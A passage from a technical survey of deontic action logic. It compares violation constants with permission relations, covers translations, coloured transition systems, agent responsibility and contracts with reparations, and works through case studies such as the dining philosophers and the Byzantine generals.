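The dummies make the translation longer because the condition that every event leads somewhere has one clause for each atom. Three primitive actions require 7 clauses, ten require 1,023 and twenty require more than a million, and each clause applies at every depth up to m.

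Castro and Maibaum's tableau method suggests a shorter list. If P(α) and ¬Pw(β) have the same label on a branch, the method infers α ⊓ β = 0, since an event of both types would be permitted and not permitted. The corresponding condition is

[α]¬V ∧ [β]V → α ⊓ β = 0

for every P(α) and Pw(β) in the formula, in every non-dummy world within m steps. This condition can replace the clauses for atoms. An event that leads nowhere from w then counts as permitted in w if it belongs to some α for which the formula contains P(α) and [α]¬V is true in w. By the condition, no such event belongs to a β for which [β]V is true, so the permission does not conflict with any prohibition. The number of clauses now depends on the number of deontic operators in the formula, not on the number of atoms.

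### Meyer's operators inside DPL

The opposite reduction needs no construction, because V can be an ordinary proposition of DPL. Meyer's definitions then work in DPL unchanged, and nested boxes can express norms on action sequences of fixed length. For example, the obligation to do α and then β becomes [−α]V ∧ [α][−β]V.

The two logics still differ on the universal action. In Meyer's semantics, [a ⊔ −a]φ means that φ is true now, but in DPL it means that φ will be true after the next step, whatever that step is. DPL thus contains the one-step part of Meyer's language but not all of its theorems.

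A DPL specification can therefore use both kinds of norm. In the shipping contract, V₁ can mark the worlds that break the norm on the bill of lading, while the permission relation determines which steps each party may take. DPL can express violation norms in the same model, but expressing DPL's permissions with V requires changing the model.

### Published translations

Demri's reduction of van der Meyden's logic to PDL, which also copies worlds, is the closest published parallel to the translation above. Other translations connect deontic action logics with modal logics of obligation. Dong's *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning* (2017) compares four logics as accounts of rational choice in games. In one game, Ann and Bob each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closer to two thirds of their average wins. If Bob chooses 100, any lower number wins for Ann. On Dong's account,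 Ann may perform a type of action if every way of performing it is rational, and ought to perform it if every rational choice is of that type. So Ann may choose a number below 50, but does not have to.

One of the four logics is Johan van Benthem's minimal deontic logic. Dong reads the points of its models as single actions rather than as states of a system. A formula φ is obligatory if it is true at every ideal point, and permitted if every point where it is true is ideal. If Q is true at exactly the ideal points, obligation is Kanger's □(Q → φ) and strong permission is □(φ → Q). A single constant is enough here because every event is a point with its own value of Q. Describing 10 worlds with different norms this way would require a point for each of the 70 world-event pairs.

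Dong translates Trypuz and Kulicki's version of Segerberg's operators into this logic. P(α) stays a permission, and F(α) becomes an obligation not to do α. Dong claims that this preserves truth, but the proof for F(α) covers only one direction. Suppose that the only way of doing α is neither legal nor illegal. Then F(α) is false, but its translation is true, because α does not occur at any ideal point. The translation is correct if every event is legal or illegal, which Segerberg's copying of outcomes can ensure. Dong's reverse translation, for formulae without nested operators, does not have this problem because it counts every non-ideal event as illegal.

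Dong also translates part of DPL into a logic by Anglberger and colleagues in which only the most general permitted action can be obligatory, as under Castro's definition. The worlds and events of the DPL model become points of a single model, and ⟨α⟩φ becomes the statement that some point is an event of α and some point satisfies φ. Dong proves only that the translation is true whenever ⟨α⟩φ is. The converse fails because the translation doesn't preserve the connection between an event and the world it leads to. In the running example, ⟨drink ⊓ −drive⟩home is false in *start*, since drinking without driving leads to the bar, but its translation is true because the model contains such an event and also contains *home*.

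The part of the translation without boxes also needs a correction. Dong translates −α as "not α", which in the combined model is true of worlds as well as events. The action −(drive ⊓ drink) is strongly permitted in *start*, but its translation is also true of the worlds *start*, *home* and *bar*. These are not permitted events, so the translated permission is false. Adding a proposition that is true only of events to the translation of every complement and of the universal action solves the problem.

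In the opposite direction, Dong identifies each event with the world it leads to, so that no two events share a destination. The translation turns obligation into Castro's P(α) ∧ F(−α). The proof assumes that at least one action is obligatory. Otherwise, Anglberger's logic can permit two actions but not the choice between them, which is impossible in DPL.

### The costs of each representation

The split model represents the same norms as the permission relation, but represents them in the structure of the system. For 10 worlds and seven events, the two compare as follows:

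| | Permission relation | V in the split model |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 10 | 22 |
| Transitions | at most 70 | 140 |
| Where the norms are | 70 entries that are each present or absent | the destinations of the transitions |
| Revoking one permission | remove one entry | redirect two transitions |

In practice, some copies are unreachable and can be left out. But the model grows quickly if there are several permission relations, as in Castro's treatment of the gentle killer. Each relation needs its own constant, and each world needs a copy for every combination of their values. With three relations, the 10 worlds become 80 and there are eight dummies.

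V also has a narrower meaning in the translation. It means only that the last step was not permitted, so it becomes false again after the next permitted step. Meyer's V can mean that a library book is still overdue. If V stayed true after a violation in the translation, every later step would again be forbidden, so a specification that needs a permanent record of violations needs other constants.

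V has an advantage when a norm depends on whether the last step was permitted. In the split model, the rule that one must report any unpermitted step is V → O(report), where O abbreviates its translation. With a permission relation, the rule takes seven formulas, ¬P(γ) → [γ]O(report) for each atom γ. The same rule also rules out a single *home*, because reporting would be obligatory there after a drunk journey but not after a sober one.

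Reusing existing software is less of an advantage here than for van der Meyden's logic, because the translation's target, DPL without its permission operators, still has joint action and a complement relative to the present world. In 2014 Castro and Maibaum knew of no tableau system for Boolean modal logic with a relative complement other than their own, which already handles P and Pw.

Using a prover for ordinary modal logic with one box for each atom would require rewriting every [α]φ as a conjunction over the atoms in α. With three primitive actions, [1]φ becomes a conjunction of seven formulae, and three nested boxes of this kind give 343 copies of φ. The prover would also need the assumption that each atom has at most one result.

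PDL avoids this expansion if it includes joint action, interpreted as the intersection of relations, but reasoning then becomes harder. Danecki proved in 1984 that satisfiability for PDL with intersection is decidable in doubly exponential time, and Lange and Lutz later proved a matching lower bound, so the problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete. Demri's translation avoids this added complexity because van der Meyden's logic has neither joint action nor complement.

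## Norms for states, transitions and separate agents, 1996 to 2023

Meyer's V classifies worlds and DPL's permission relation classifies the events in them, but most codes of rules contain norms on both actions and states. A university may forbid its teachers to disclose a student's file, and also forbid more than four people in a lift. Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* that even criminal law, which supposedly concerns only acts, forbids states such as possessing certain drugs. Logics that give worlds and transitions separate statuses must specify how the two are connected.

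José Carmo and Andrew Jones addressed the problem for databases in *Deontic database constraints, violation and recovery* (1996). An ordinary integrity constraint is a condition that every state of a database has to satisfy, so the database rejects any update that would break it. This does not suit norms, because a library database that rejected the entry "this book is overdue" would fail to record the violation, and the book would still be overdue. Carmo and Jones therefore proposed "soft" constraints, which a state ought to satisfy but may fail to satisfy. These are appropriate when events outside the system's control cause violations, or when preventing violations would take too many resources.

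Their models divide both states and transitions into ideal and sub-ideal ones. Three necessity operators express truth in all states, in all ideal states and in all sub-ideal states, and three similar operators apply to transitions. The operator for ideal states is the obligation operator of standard deontic logic. The operator for sub-ideal states can express strong permission, because p is strongly permitted when every state where p is true is ideal, which is equivalent to p being false in all sub-ideal states.

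### The green-green-green rule

The computer scientists Marek Sergot and Robert Craven presented nC+, a language for specifying such systems, in *Deontic Logic and Artificial Normative Systems* (2006), edited by Goble and Meyer. nC+ extends C+, a language for describing what actions change and which facts persist when nothing changes them. A description in C+ defines worlds and labelled transitions, and nC+ adds rules about which of these are not permitted. Those that are not permitted are red, and the rest are green unless the following condition makes them red.

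Sergot and Craven require that a green transition from a green world always ends in a green world. They call this the green-green-green constraint. It is equivalent to the condition that every transition from a green world to a red world is red:

1. Assume the green-green-green rule, and take a transition from a green world to a red one. If it were green, the rule would make its final world green, which it is not. So the transition is red.
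2. Conversely, assume that every transition from a green world to a red one is red. Then a green transition from a green world cannot end in a red world, so it ends in a green one.

The rule determines the colour of a transition in only one of four cases.

| First world | Final world | Colour of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| green | green | green or red |
| green | red | red |
| red | green | green or red |
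| red | red | green or red |

A red transition may end in a green world. Sergot and Craven argue that this is common, because an acceptable and an unacceptable transition may connect the same two worlds. In the drive-and-drink example, *start* and *home* can both be green while the sober journey is green and the drunk one is red. If red transitions had to end in red worlds, the drunk journey would make *home* red, and the green-green-green rule would then make the sober journey red too.

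Meyer's reduction forbids someone with an overdue library book to read a newspaper because it ignores the colour of the world where the action starts. The green-green-green rule avoids this by applying only to transitions from green worlds. Like Dignum and colleagues' operator F⁻, the rule concerns only steps that create a violation.

### Getting from bad to worse

However, the rule has no effect on transitions that start in a red world. In another example by Sergot and Craven, agent a knows a secret that b and c are not permitted to know, and nobody who learns it forgets it. Telling b leads from a green world to a red one, so that transition is red. Telling c afterwards leads from one red world to another, so that transition is green by default, although it breaks a second norm.

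Sergot and Craven's solution is to name the norms and compare worlds by which norms they violate. One world is worse than another if it violates all the same norms and at least one more. Under the generalised rule, any transition to a worse world is red. Once b has learned the secret, the world violates the norm about b. If c then learns it too, the world violates both norms, so telling c is red.

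The result depends on how the modeller divides up the norms. If a single norm requires that neither b nor c know the secret, the world violates it as soon as either knows, so telling the other makes the world no worse and is green again. The rule also does not apply to worlds that violate different norms. Moving a car from a fire lane to a bus stop ends one violation and begins another, so neither world is worse than the other, and the move is green unless a separate norm forbids it. Sergot and Craven left such cases open on purpose. They saw a plausible case for several stronger rules but preferred not to build any into the language.

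For computation, nC+ is translated into a general logic of causes. In the version with two colours, one violation constant gives the colour of the world at each moment and another gives the colour of the transition that follows. The green-green-green rule becomes a causal rule by which the transition at time i is red if the world at i is green and the world at i + 1 is red. No law of C+ has this form, because its laws about actions refer only to the present world and what happens in it. So nC+ reduces to the logic of causes behind C+, but not to C+ itself.

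### One language for both kinds of norm

In 2017 Kulicki and Trypuz connected a deontic logic of actions with a separate deontic logic of states by means of bridging definitions. With Craven and Sergot, they then moved the connection into a single modal language for coloured transition systems. An example from the 2017 paper is a building contract, which says what the builder has to deliver, while safety rules limit how the builder may work. Suppose that the builder takes one step, after which the deadline has passed. Three norms apply:

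- Unsafe actions are forbidden.
- It is forbidden that the deadline has passed and the work is not done.
- It is forbidden that an accident has happened.

The first norm colours transitions, and the other two colour worlds. Kulicki and colleagues then define a second colouring of transitions, in which a transition is red if it was already red or leads from a green world to a red one.

| Action | Result | Colour from the safety norm | Colour with the norms on worlds |
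|---|---|---|---|
| safe | work done | green | green |
| safe | work not done | green | red |
| unsafe | work done | red | red |
| unsafe | work not done | red | red |
| unsafe | accident | red | red |

The builder ought to work safely under the first colouring, and to work safely and finish under the second. The green-green-green rule thus changes from a condition on models to part of a definition, which a modeller can use or leave out.

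In the table, the same safe action is green if the work gets done and red if it does not, because colours belong to transitions and an action may have several possible results. In DPL, an event has at most one result in each world, so the modeller would have to treat "work safely and finish" and "work safely without finishing" as different events.

### A violation constant for transitions

The language has two kinds of formulae, one about worlds and one about transitions. Let V mean "this world is red", as before, and let Vₜ mean "this transition is red". Let □ₜ mean "for every transition from the present world", and let ◇ₜ mean "for some transition from the present world". In the notation used so far, the operators for actions are:

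- F(α) is □ₜ(α → Vₜ).
- O(α) is □ₜ(¬Vₜ → α).
- Pw(α) is ◇ₜ(α ∧ ¬Vₜ).

Kulicki and colleagues do not define strong permission, which would be □ₜ(α → ¬Vₜ). A state p is forbidden if □(p → V), where □ covers all worlds. Norms on states are therefore the same everywhere in a model, whereas norms on actions can vary from world to world. Kulicki and colleagues regard their definitions as essentially Anderson's and Kanger's reduction, with a second constant for transitions.

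The second constant, Vₜ, can replace DPL's permission relation without copying worlds, which V alone could not do. Vₜ has a value for each transition, so it can represent any permission relation if every event can occur in every world. But the modeller still has to supply the same facts, now as the truth values of a proposition about transitions.

An event that cannot occur has no transition and therefore no colour. The cash machine without paper, which in DPL still ought to print a receipt, has only red transitions left. O(α) is then true for every α, because no green transition makes it false, so the machine both ought to print and ought not to print. Kulicki and colleagues list the general law that O(α) and O(−α) are both true exactly when every transition from the present world is red. Representing unfulfillable obligations therefore requires the dummy worlds described earlier, or something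 similar.

### From norms to colours

Kulicki and colleagues start with an uncoloured system and a list of norms, so someone who writes a specification does not colour transitions one by one. Each norm requires whatever meets a certain description to be red, and the description cannot mention colours. They then choose the most permissive colouring, the one with the least red that satisfies all the norms.

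There is always exactly one such colouring. Suppose two colourings satisfy the norms, and a third makes red only what is red in both. Any transition that meets the description in some norm is red in both, so it is red in the third, which therefore also satisfies the norms. The same argument applies to any number of colourings at once. Everything that no norm makes red is green, so the closure principle holds by default. The argument depends on the form of the norms, and if they can have exceptions and priorities, several colourings may be equally good.

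A green transition is not always advisable. In another example, a person has an overdue debt of £20,000 and £10,000 in cash, and can either buy a car or repay half the debt. All worlds with an overdue debt are red, so both options lead from a red world to a red world. Meyer's rule makes both transitions red, and the green-green-green rule makes neither red. Comparing violations does not help either, because buying the car leaves the same debt overdue and so violates no new norm.

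Kulicki and colleagues consider a complementary rule for red worlds. A transition from a red world to a red world is red if some green transition from the first world leads to a green world. If the debt were only £10,000, this rule would forbid buying the car, because the person could clear the debt instead. With a debt of £20,000, no transition leads to a green world, so the rule has no effect. The specification therefore needs an explicit norm, debt ∧ cash → F(−pay), which forbids anyone with an overdue debt and cash from failing to pay. Buying the car is then the only red transition. They consider the green-green-green rule hard to challenge, but doubt that the complementary rule is always appropriate, especially with several agents.

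### Each agent's part of a joint transition

A single transition may include the actions of many agents, and its colour does not determine who is responsible for it. *Agent strands in the action language nC+* (Craven and Sergot, 2008) added strands to the framework, where a strand is one agent's part of a transition. Formally, a function assigns to each agent and each transition the action that the agent performs in that transition.

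Sergot's *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of norm. System norms express the designer's view of which worlds and transitions are acceptable overall. Agent-specific norms are meant to guide one agent, whose program must take them into account in some way. Each agent therefore has its own colouring, so the same transition can be red for one agent and green for another.

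An example from Sergot's *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (2008) shows why the two can differ. Agents a and b stand at either end of a table with a vase on it. If only one lifts its end, the table tilts, and the vase falls and breaks. The agents may be people, robots or simple machines, and may not know about the vase or each other. Suppose a lifts and b does not. Sergot asks whether a, b, both together or neither is responsible for the breakage.

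If a system norm forbids breaking the vase, the transition is red, but neither agent's part explains this by itself. Lifting is harmless if the other agent lifts too, and not lifting is harmless if the other agent does not lift either. If we blame an agent whenever a different choice by that agent alone would have saved the vase, we have to blame both. If we blame an agent only when its own part made the damage certain, we can blame neither, because only the two parts together made it certain.

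One way to assign responsibility is to add a norm for each agent, for example that each ought to lift.

| a | b | Vase | System | For a | For b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lifts | lifts | intact | green | green | green |
| lifts | does not lift | breaks | red | green | red |
| does not lift | lifts | breaks | red | red | green |
| does not lift | does not lift | intact | green | red | red |

If both agents comply, the vase is safe, and if only one does, the other is at fault. But a norm forbidding each agent to lift would protect the vase equally well and reverse the blame in the two middle rows, so the physical facts do not determine which agent is at fault. In the last row, the system norm is satisfied even though every agent has broken a norm.

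Sergot uses strands to separate kinds of non-compliance. An agent may be unable to comply, may do its best and fail because of what others do, or may be able to comply but not do so. In the table, each agent can always comply, so every breach is of the last kind. This changes if a's norm instead concerns the result, so that every world with a broken vase is red for a, because b can then make the transition red for a whatever a does.

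This raises the problem of moral luck, which Kulicki and colleagues mention in connection with norms that depend on how an action turns out. They describe the absence of moral luck as a further principle that one might require of norms. For agents, one can state it as the requirement that a transition's colour for an agent depends only on the present world and the agent's own part. This requirement conflicts with the green-green-green rule if the rule applies to a's colours:

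1. The world with the intact vase is green for a, and the worlds with a broken vase are red for a. So the two transitions in which the vase breaks are red for a.
2. In one of them a lifts, and in the other a does not.
3. Without moral luck, every transition in which a lifts has the same colour for a, and so has every transition in which a does not.
4. All four transitions are therefore red for a, and a cannot comply at all.

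The designer has to give up one of the three assumptions. The simplest choice is to keep the norm about the vase as a system norm and give the agents only norms on their own actions, as in the table.

### Constants for actions and instruments

In 2020, Kees van Berkel, Tim Lyon and Francesco Olivieri presented the Logic of Agency and Norms (LAN), whose constants apply to worlds rather than transitions. Each agent has a violation constant, and further constants record which action an agent has just performed, much like Castro's Done. "Whenever agent i does α, the result is φ" then means that φ is true in every next world where the constant recording that i has just done α is true. The reduction therefore removes both the deontic operators and the separate box for each action, leaving ordinary modal operators and constants.

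A world therefore has to record how the agents got there, and the modeller has to split *home* again. Coloured transitions avoid the split.

LAN can combine actions and results in one norm without a second kind of formula. Van Berkel and colleagues use it to study norms of instrumentality, which require or forbid an action as a means to a certain end. Under insider trading rules, for example, a trader may make a profit and may have information that is not public, but must not use the information to make the profit. The simplest formula for this makes the trader's violation constant true in every next world where the trader has used the information and made a profit. This is a little too strict, because it also covers a profit that had nothing to do with the information. A more exact formula would have to express that the use of the information led to the profit.

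LAN is decidable. The proof uses the finite model property, meaning that every satisfiable formula is true in some finite model. An algorithm can test a formula by searching for a proof from the axioms while checking larger and larger finite models for a counterexample. Since the axioms are complete, one of the two searches eventually succeeds.

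## Specifying norms for systems with several agents

The idea of soft constraints, whose violations a database records instead of rejecting, predates Carmo and Jones's 1996 paper. Meyer and colleagues credit Wieringa, Meyer and Weigand's *Specifying dynamic and deontic integrity constraints* (1989) with the insight that designers need to state such constraints, for example that a salary should never decrease or that a bank account should not be overdrawn.

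Meyer's reduction suits this task because an overdraft is a fact about a state. Let V₁ be true exactly when the balance is negative. If someone with $30 in an account withdraws $50, V₁ is true afterwards, so the withdrawal is forbidden without a separate rule about withdrawals. Any other way of overdrawing the account is forbidden for the same reason. A constant can also include the person and the action concerned. In the library example, the constant that triggers the fine includes the reader and the book, so it shows which norm was broken and by whom.

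The drawback seen with the overdue book and the newspaper is worse here. Paying $10 into an account that is $20 overdrawn leaves the balance negative, so under the reduction the payment is forbidden, even though it is a step towards compliance.

### Who acts and who chooses

The library also has duties, such as sending a reminder if a reader still has a book after 21 days. The difference between its duties and the readers' matters to a programmer, who can make the library's system send every reminder but cannot make readers return their books. In Meyer's logic a formula can mention the reader as a parameter of the action "return", but the semantics does not treat the reader as the one who acts. Wieringa and Meyer (1993), in *Actors, actions, and initiative in normative system specification*, therefore label each event with the actor who initiates it, so that i:a means that actor i initiates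 a.

Wieringa and Meyer also label some choices with the actor who makes them. The idea comes from computer science, where a machine with two buttons may let the user press either one, or may block one so that the user only finds out which button works. With many actors, there are more possibilities than the user choosing or the machine choosing. Wieringa and Meyer write i:(α ⊕ β) for an "active" choice, which actor i makes. In a "passive" choice, α ⊔ β, the specification leaves open which action occurs, and no actor has to be choosing.

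Distinguishing active from passive choice gives free-choice permission without strong permission. Weak permission to buy chewing gum still implies weak permission for the passive choice between buying gum and killing the queen, but not for an active choice between them. If an actor i may choose between i's own actions a and b, then i may do a and i may do b. This law has no counterpart when someone else chooses, as when a librarian decides whether a reader returns a book or replaces it. Wieringa and Meyer call this an imposed choice. In a second version of their logic, choosing an option is a separate action, so a specification can state exactly when an actor may make the choice. This version has more axioms, but they consider it closer to intuition.

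The labels identify who initiates an action, but the norms still reduce to V, which is true or false of a whole world. If the reader and the library both have duties and V is true, we need a separate constant for each agent to tell who failed.

### Philosophers who fall ill

Castro's case studies use the permission relation. One adapts Dijkstra's puzzle about philosophers who sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat, just as computer processes may need shared resources. In Castro's version the pasta may be contaminated, so a philosopher who is eating may fall ill and go to the bathroom, possibly taking the forks. An ill philosopher represents a process that fails while holding a resource.

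Philosophers eat for one step at a time, and the specification has one norm for each of them:

eating ↔ O(put down left ⊓ put down right)

Each philosopher also has two violation constants. The constant v₁ becomes true when the philosopher ought to put down both forks and does not, and v₂ is true if v₁ is true and the philosopher holds exactly one fork.

| Forks an ill philosopher keeps | v₁ | v₂ | Forks left for the two neighbours |
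|---|---|---|---|
| none | false | false | both |
| one | true | true | one |
| two | true | false | neither |

To recover, the philosopher puts the forks down. Putting down both makes v₁ false, and a philosopher with one fork makes v₁ and v₂ false by putting it down. Castro then proves what each violation means for the others:

1. If v₁ is true and v₂ false forever, neither the ill philosopher nor either neighbour ever eats.
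2. Suppose an ill philosopher keeps only the left fork forever, and neither the neighbour on the right nor the next philosopher along ever falls ill. Then it is possible for the right-hand neighbour to eat at some point.

The proof of the second result goes through the possible states of the two healthy philosophers. Each is thinking, hungry or eating, and since two neighbours can never both be hungry or both be eating, seven combinations remain. In each, the neighbour can eat after some sequence of steps. The same is true if the ill philosopher first keeps both forks and later puts one down, so this partial recovery helps another philosopher.

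The result shows only that the neighbour may eat, since the next philosopher along could take the shared fork every time. Castro expects, but does not prove, that a fairness assumption (anyone who has the chance to eat often enough does eat) would guarantee that one of the neighbours eats.

Meyer's reduction would forbid an ill philosopher to put down only one of two forks, even though this lets a neighbour eat, just as it would forbid the small payment into the overdrawn account.

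However, these proofs do not need the permission relation. Under the norm, the obligation is in force exactly when a philosopher is eating, so we can replace the obligation with "eating" throughout the axioms for v₁. Any model of the new axioms becomes a model of the old ones if, when a philosopher is eating, we permit only putting down both forks, and otherwise permit everything. Both sets of axioms therefore give the same theorems about eating and violations.

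### Generals who betray

Castro's version of the Byzantine generals relies more on deontic operators. A general and several lieutenants must agree whether to attack, but they can only send each other messages, and some lieutenants may be traitors. The general and lieutenants represent computers that must agree even though some are faulty. Castro uses three levels of norms. Lieutenants ought not to betray, those who receive enough orders to attack ought to pass them on, and traitors ought not to lie, where lying means forwarding an order they never received. Each lieutenant has a violation constant that is true if that lieutenant is a traitor.

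Castro sketches a proof that all loyal lieutenants have made the same decision after m + 1 rounds of messages if there are at most m traitors, traitors do not lie, and loyal lieutenants fulfil their obligations. The last two assumptions are simple to write with deontic operators. For every action α, if the relevant operator makes α obligatory, then α is done next, and if it forbids α, then α is not done. Without these operators, the specifier would have to collect each duty from the axioms and repeat it in the assumption. If a traitor lies, agreement can fail with only three participants. For example, the general decides to retreat, but the traitor forwards an order to attack that nobody sent, and the other lieutenant attacks.

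The example also counts against defining "forbidden" as ⟨α⟩V. Under that definition, forbidding every lieutenant to betray implies that every lieutenant can betray, which is inconsistent with the assumption that at most m of them do. DPL avoids this problem because its prohibitions imply nothing about ability.

### Keeping violations local

A specification of a large system is easier to write and check if each component has its own specification. But when designers combine the components, a violation in one should not count as a violation in another. In Castro's method, the models of a component may also contain external events, in which none of the component's own actions occurs. A model is acceptable only if it is equivalent, for all formulae of the component's language, to a model without external events. In particular, external events cannot change the component's propositions or violation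 constants. Castro adds axioms that express this requirement whenever a component becomes part of a larger system, and proves that every theorem about the component remains a theorem about the system.

Castro draws a diagram for each component to describe how violations develop. The points of the diagram are the sets of violation constants that can be true together. An arrow leads from one set to a larger one if the component can carry out a sequence of actions that always takes it from the first set to the second. A similar diagram for recovery has arrows to smaller sets.

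Take a cooler for a computer processor. If its sensor reports a high temperature, the cooler ought to be switched on. Any other action then makes v true, and switching the cooler on makes v false. The diagram has one arrow, from no violation to v. A system with two such coolers has four sets of violations: none, v₁, v₂, and both. How the coolers affect each other depends on which actions they share:

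- If they share no actions, each cooler keeps its own diagram. One can always carry out its sequence while only that cooler acts, and the locality axioms keep the other cooler's constant unchanged.
- If they have one sensor and one switch in common, a failure to respond to a high temperature violates both norms at once, so v₁ can no longer become true alone.
- If they share only the switch, the diagrams remain independent. Switching on is always permitted, so by the stronger version of Castro's axiom about permitted actions it never causes a violation.

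Castro generalises the last case in the slogan "Coordination on safe actions is safe", where an action is safe if it is permitted in every state and at every level.

Each philosopher and each fork can now be a separate component. Philosophers share actions only with the forks, which have no violations, so one philosopher's recovery does not cause a violation by another. Castro also redefines the constants so that v₁ means that the philosopher ought to have put down the left fork and did not, and v₂ means the same for the right fork. A philosopher who has kept both forks then clears one violation at a time. Under the old definitions, putting down one of two forks made v₂ true, so the axiom about permitted actions would have forbidden this step. As in Sergot and Craven's example of the secret, whether a change counts as an improvement depends on how the modeller divides up the violations.

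Castro's theorems guarantee that the whole system keeps the arrows of each component, but the system may also have others. A designer still has to examine the combined specification to rule out further ways for violations to arise.

### Checking a system with existing tools

Castro's tableau method decides whether a formula is a theorem, but nobody had implemented it when Acosta, Kilmurray and colleagues wrote *Model Checking Propositional Deontic Temporal Logic via a µ-calculus Characterization*. To check particular systems, they translate DPL, with its operators for time, into the µ-calculus, a modal logic that can express repetition. Model checkers, which are programs that test whether a given system satisfies a formula, already exist for the µ-calculus.

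The translation copies the permission relation into propositions, one for each event. Its clause for strong permission covers only events that can occur in the present world, whereas in DPL a forbidden event of α makes P(α) false even if it cannot occur. To match DPL, the translation can drop this restriction and list only the events of the model.

The operator Done also requires copying worlds, because a µ-calculus formula about the present world cannot refer to the last event. Each world gets one copy for every event that may have led to it and one for the start.

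The test case is a producer that sends items to a consumer through a channel that may lose messages. The producer resends each item until it receives an acknowledgement. The model has four worlds (waiting, produced, passed and consumed) and six events, so the translated model can have up to 28 worlds. Only the two events in which a message is lost are forbidden. When the channel loses an item, the system goes from "produced" back to "produced", so the resulting world doesn't show that a forbidden event occurred. As with the drunk journey to *home*, DPL can forbid the event without splitting a world.

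Acosta and colleagues checked five properties, and three were true. One of the three is that the system is obliged to produce an item whenever it is waiting. But the model permits exactly the events that can occur without a loss, and producing is the only such event in that world, so the obligation just restates what is possible in the model.

Two of the formulas are false. P(send) is false after an item has been produced because one way of sending the item is to send it and lose it, which is not permitted. The designer may have wanted only weak permission. The other false formula is meant to state that, once an item has been produced, the system ought not to produce another until the consumer has consumed the first. Acosta and colleagues wrote the norm as O(−produce), which under Castro's definition requires every way of not producing to be permitted. Losing a message is a way of not producing,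 so the obligation fails. F(produce) would express the norm better, but the whole formula would still be false, because "until" implies that the item is eventually consumed and the channel might lose every message.

### Contracts with reparations

Contracts usually specify what happens if someone breaks them. The specifications discussed so far need a separate rule for this, such as V → O(pay). Prisacariu and Schneider's contract logic, which Castro and Kulicki describe, includes the consequence in the obligation itself. O_C(α) means that α is obligatory and that the norm C, called the reparation, comes into force if someone fails to do α. Prohibitions have reparations too, and C can be another obligation with its own reparation.

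An obligation of this kind is true in a world if four conditions are met:

1. It is possible to do α.
2. Every step of α leads to a world with the mark "obligatory" for each primitive action in that step.
3. No other transition that departs from α leads to a world with such a mark.
4. C is true at the end of every way of failing to do α.

If α is a sequence, someone can fail at any step, as in Meyer's account of "post, then phone". C may therefore come into force at different times.

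By the fourth condition, no one can break the obligation without C coming into force. If C is the contradiction ⊥, which is false in every world, the obligation can be true only if nobody can break it, so an "absolute" obligation amounts to a necessity. Suppose a reader ought to return a book, with an absolute obligation to pay as the reparation. The model then cannot contain a reader who neither returns the book nor pays afterwards. To describe such a reader, the modeller has to give the duty to pay a further reparation. The chain of reparations must end either with a duty that nobody can break or with one whose breach has no further consequences. Meyer's constants avoid this choice because V can be true without anything following from it.

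Prisacariu and Schneider's logic avoids Ross's paradox and makes every obligatory action permitted. If models meet one further condition, a duty to do α with reparation C₁ and a duty to do β with reparation C₂ together imply a duty to do both, with reparation "C₁ or C₂". This suits a contract in which either reparation is enough, but not one in which each breach has its own penalty. The language has no symbols for the parties, so the modeller has to use separate primitive actions such as "buyer pays" and "seller delivers". The deontic operators are defined only by their truth conditions, without axioms.

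### Adding a norm to a system

Norms also change while a system is in use. *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change* (Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, 2016) introduced an operator [n]φ, which means that φ is true after norm n has been added. Its models use violation constants, and in them every action is always possible and has exactly one result.

A norm on states consists of a condition, a violation constant, and a set of repair actions. Once the norm is added, the constant is true in every state that meets the condition, until someone performs a repair action. In the main example, travellers can enter and leave a train station, and the new norm makes being in the station a violation until the traveller buys a subscription. A traveller who enters without having bought one is in violation. A traveller already in the station when the norm is added is in violation at once.

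The present state of the original model does not record whether the traveller has a subscription. Adding the norm therefore makes two copies of each state, one in which the norm is active and one in which it is repaired. Buying a subscription leads from an active copy to a repaired one. The modeller no longer has to split worlds by hand, but each norm doubles the number of states, so ten norms turn the station's two states into 2,048.

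Norms on actions also have a set of trigger actions. For example, someone who enters the station without checking in is in violation until they leave. Such a norm starts in the repaired copy and becomes active when someone performs a trigger action. An action that is both a trigger and a repair counts as a trigger.

One can also predict the effects of a norm without building the larger model. Write n for the subscription norm and v for its violation constant. Three of the laws are:

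- [n]v is equivalent to station ∨ v.
- If a is a repair action, [n][a]φ is equivalent to [a]φ.
- If a is any other action, [n][a]φ is equivalent to [a][n]φ.

To find out whether entering will be a violation, we evaluate [n][enter]v. By the third law this is [enter][n]v, and by the first it is [enter](station ∨ v), which is true outside the station. For a traveller who first buys a subscription, [n][buy][enter]v becomes [buy][enter]v by the second law, which is false because nothing was a violation before. Similar laws remove the operator from every formula without changing its truth value, and this reduction makes the logic decidable.

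The order in which norms are added matters. Suppose one norm makes the violation v true in every state, and another makes the violation v′ true in every state where v is true. If the first is added before the second, v′ is true everywhere. In the opposite order, v′ is true only where v was already true.

Knobbout and colleagues deliberately leave agents out of their logic, so a norm on "enter" applies to anyone who enters. The Grant and Revoke updates also change norms, but without copying worlds. They have no repair actions, so restoring a permission after someone has paid requires an explicit second update.

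### Comparing the two ways of specifying norms

The applications allow a comparison on five practical questions.

| Question | Violation constants | Permission relation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose act broke the norm? | needs a constant for each agent | needs a relation for each agent |
| Can it forbid an act that leaves no trace? | only if the model splits worlds | yes |
| Which norm was broken? | needs a constant for each norm | needs a level for each norm, and constants to remember the breach |
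| Can the norms change? | yes, by copying worlds | yes, by adding and removing permissions |
| Can existing tools check it? | yes, tools for the underlying modal logic | yes, after a translation |

Neither approach automatically identifies the responsible agent. If two agents act in the same step, a constant describes the world they produce together, and a permission relation describes their joint event. The temporal STIT logic of 2025 mentioned at the beginning avoids this by giving each agent a set of allowed actions, so that a forbidden choice always belongs to one agent. Agent strands do something similar for coloured transitions. But as the vase example showed, someone first has to decide how to divide a norm for the group into norms for its members.

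The second question separates the approaches most clearly, and the difficulty also arises outside Meyer's reduction. In Cignarale's logic of 2026, obligations depend on the average value of an action's outcomes. Two actions with the same possible outcomes have the same average, so the logic cannot forbid one and allow the other. The modeller has to make the outcomes different, just as Meyer's reduction requires two versions of *home*.

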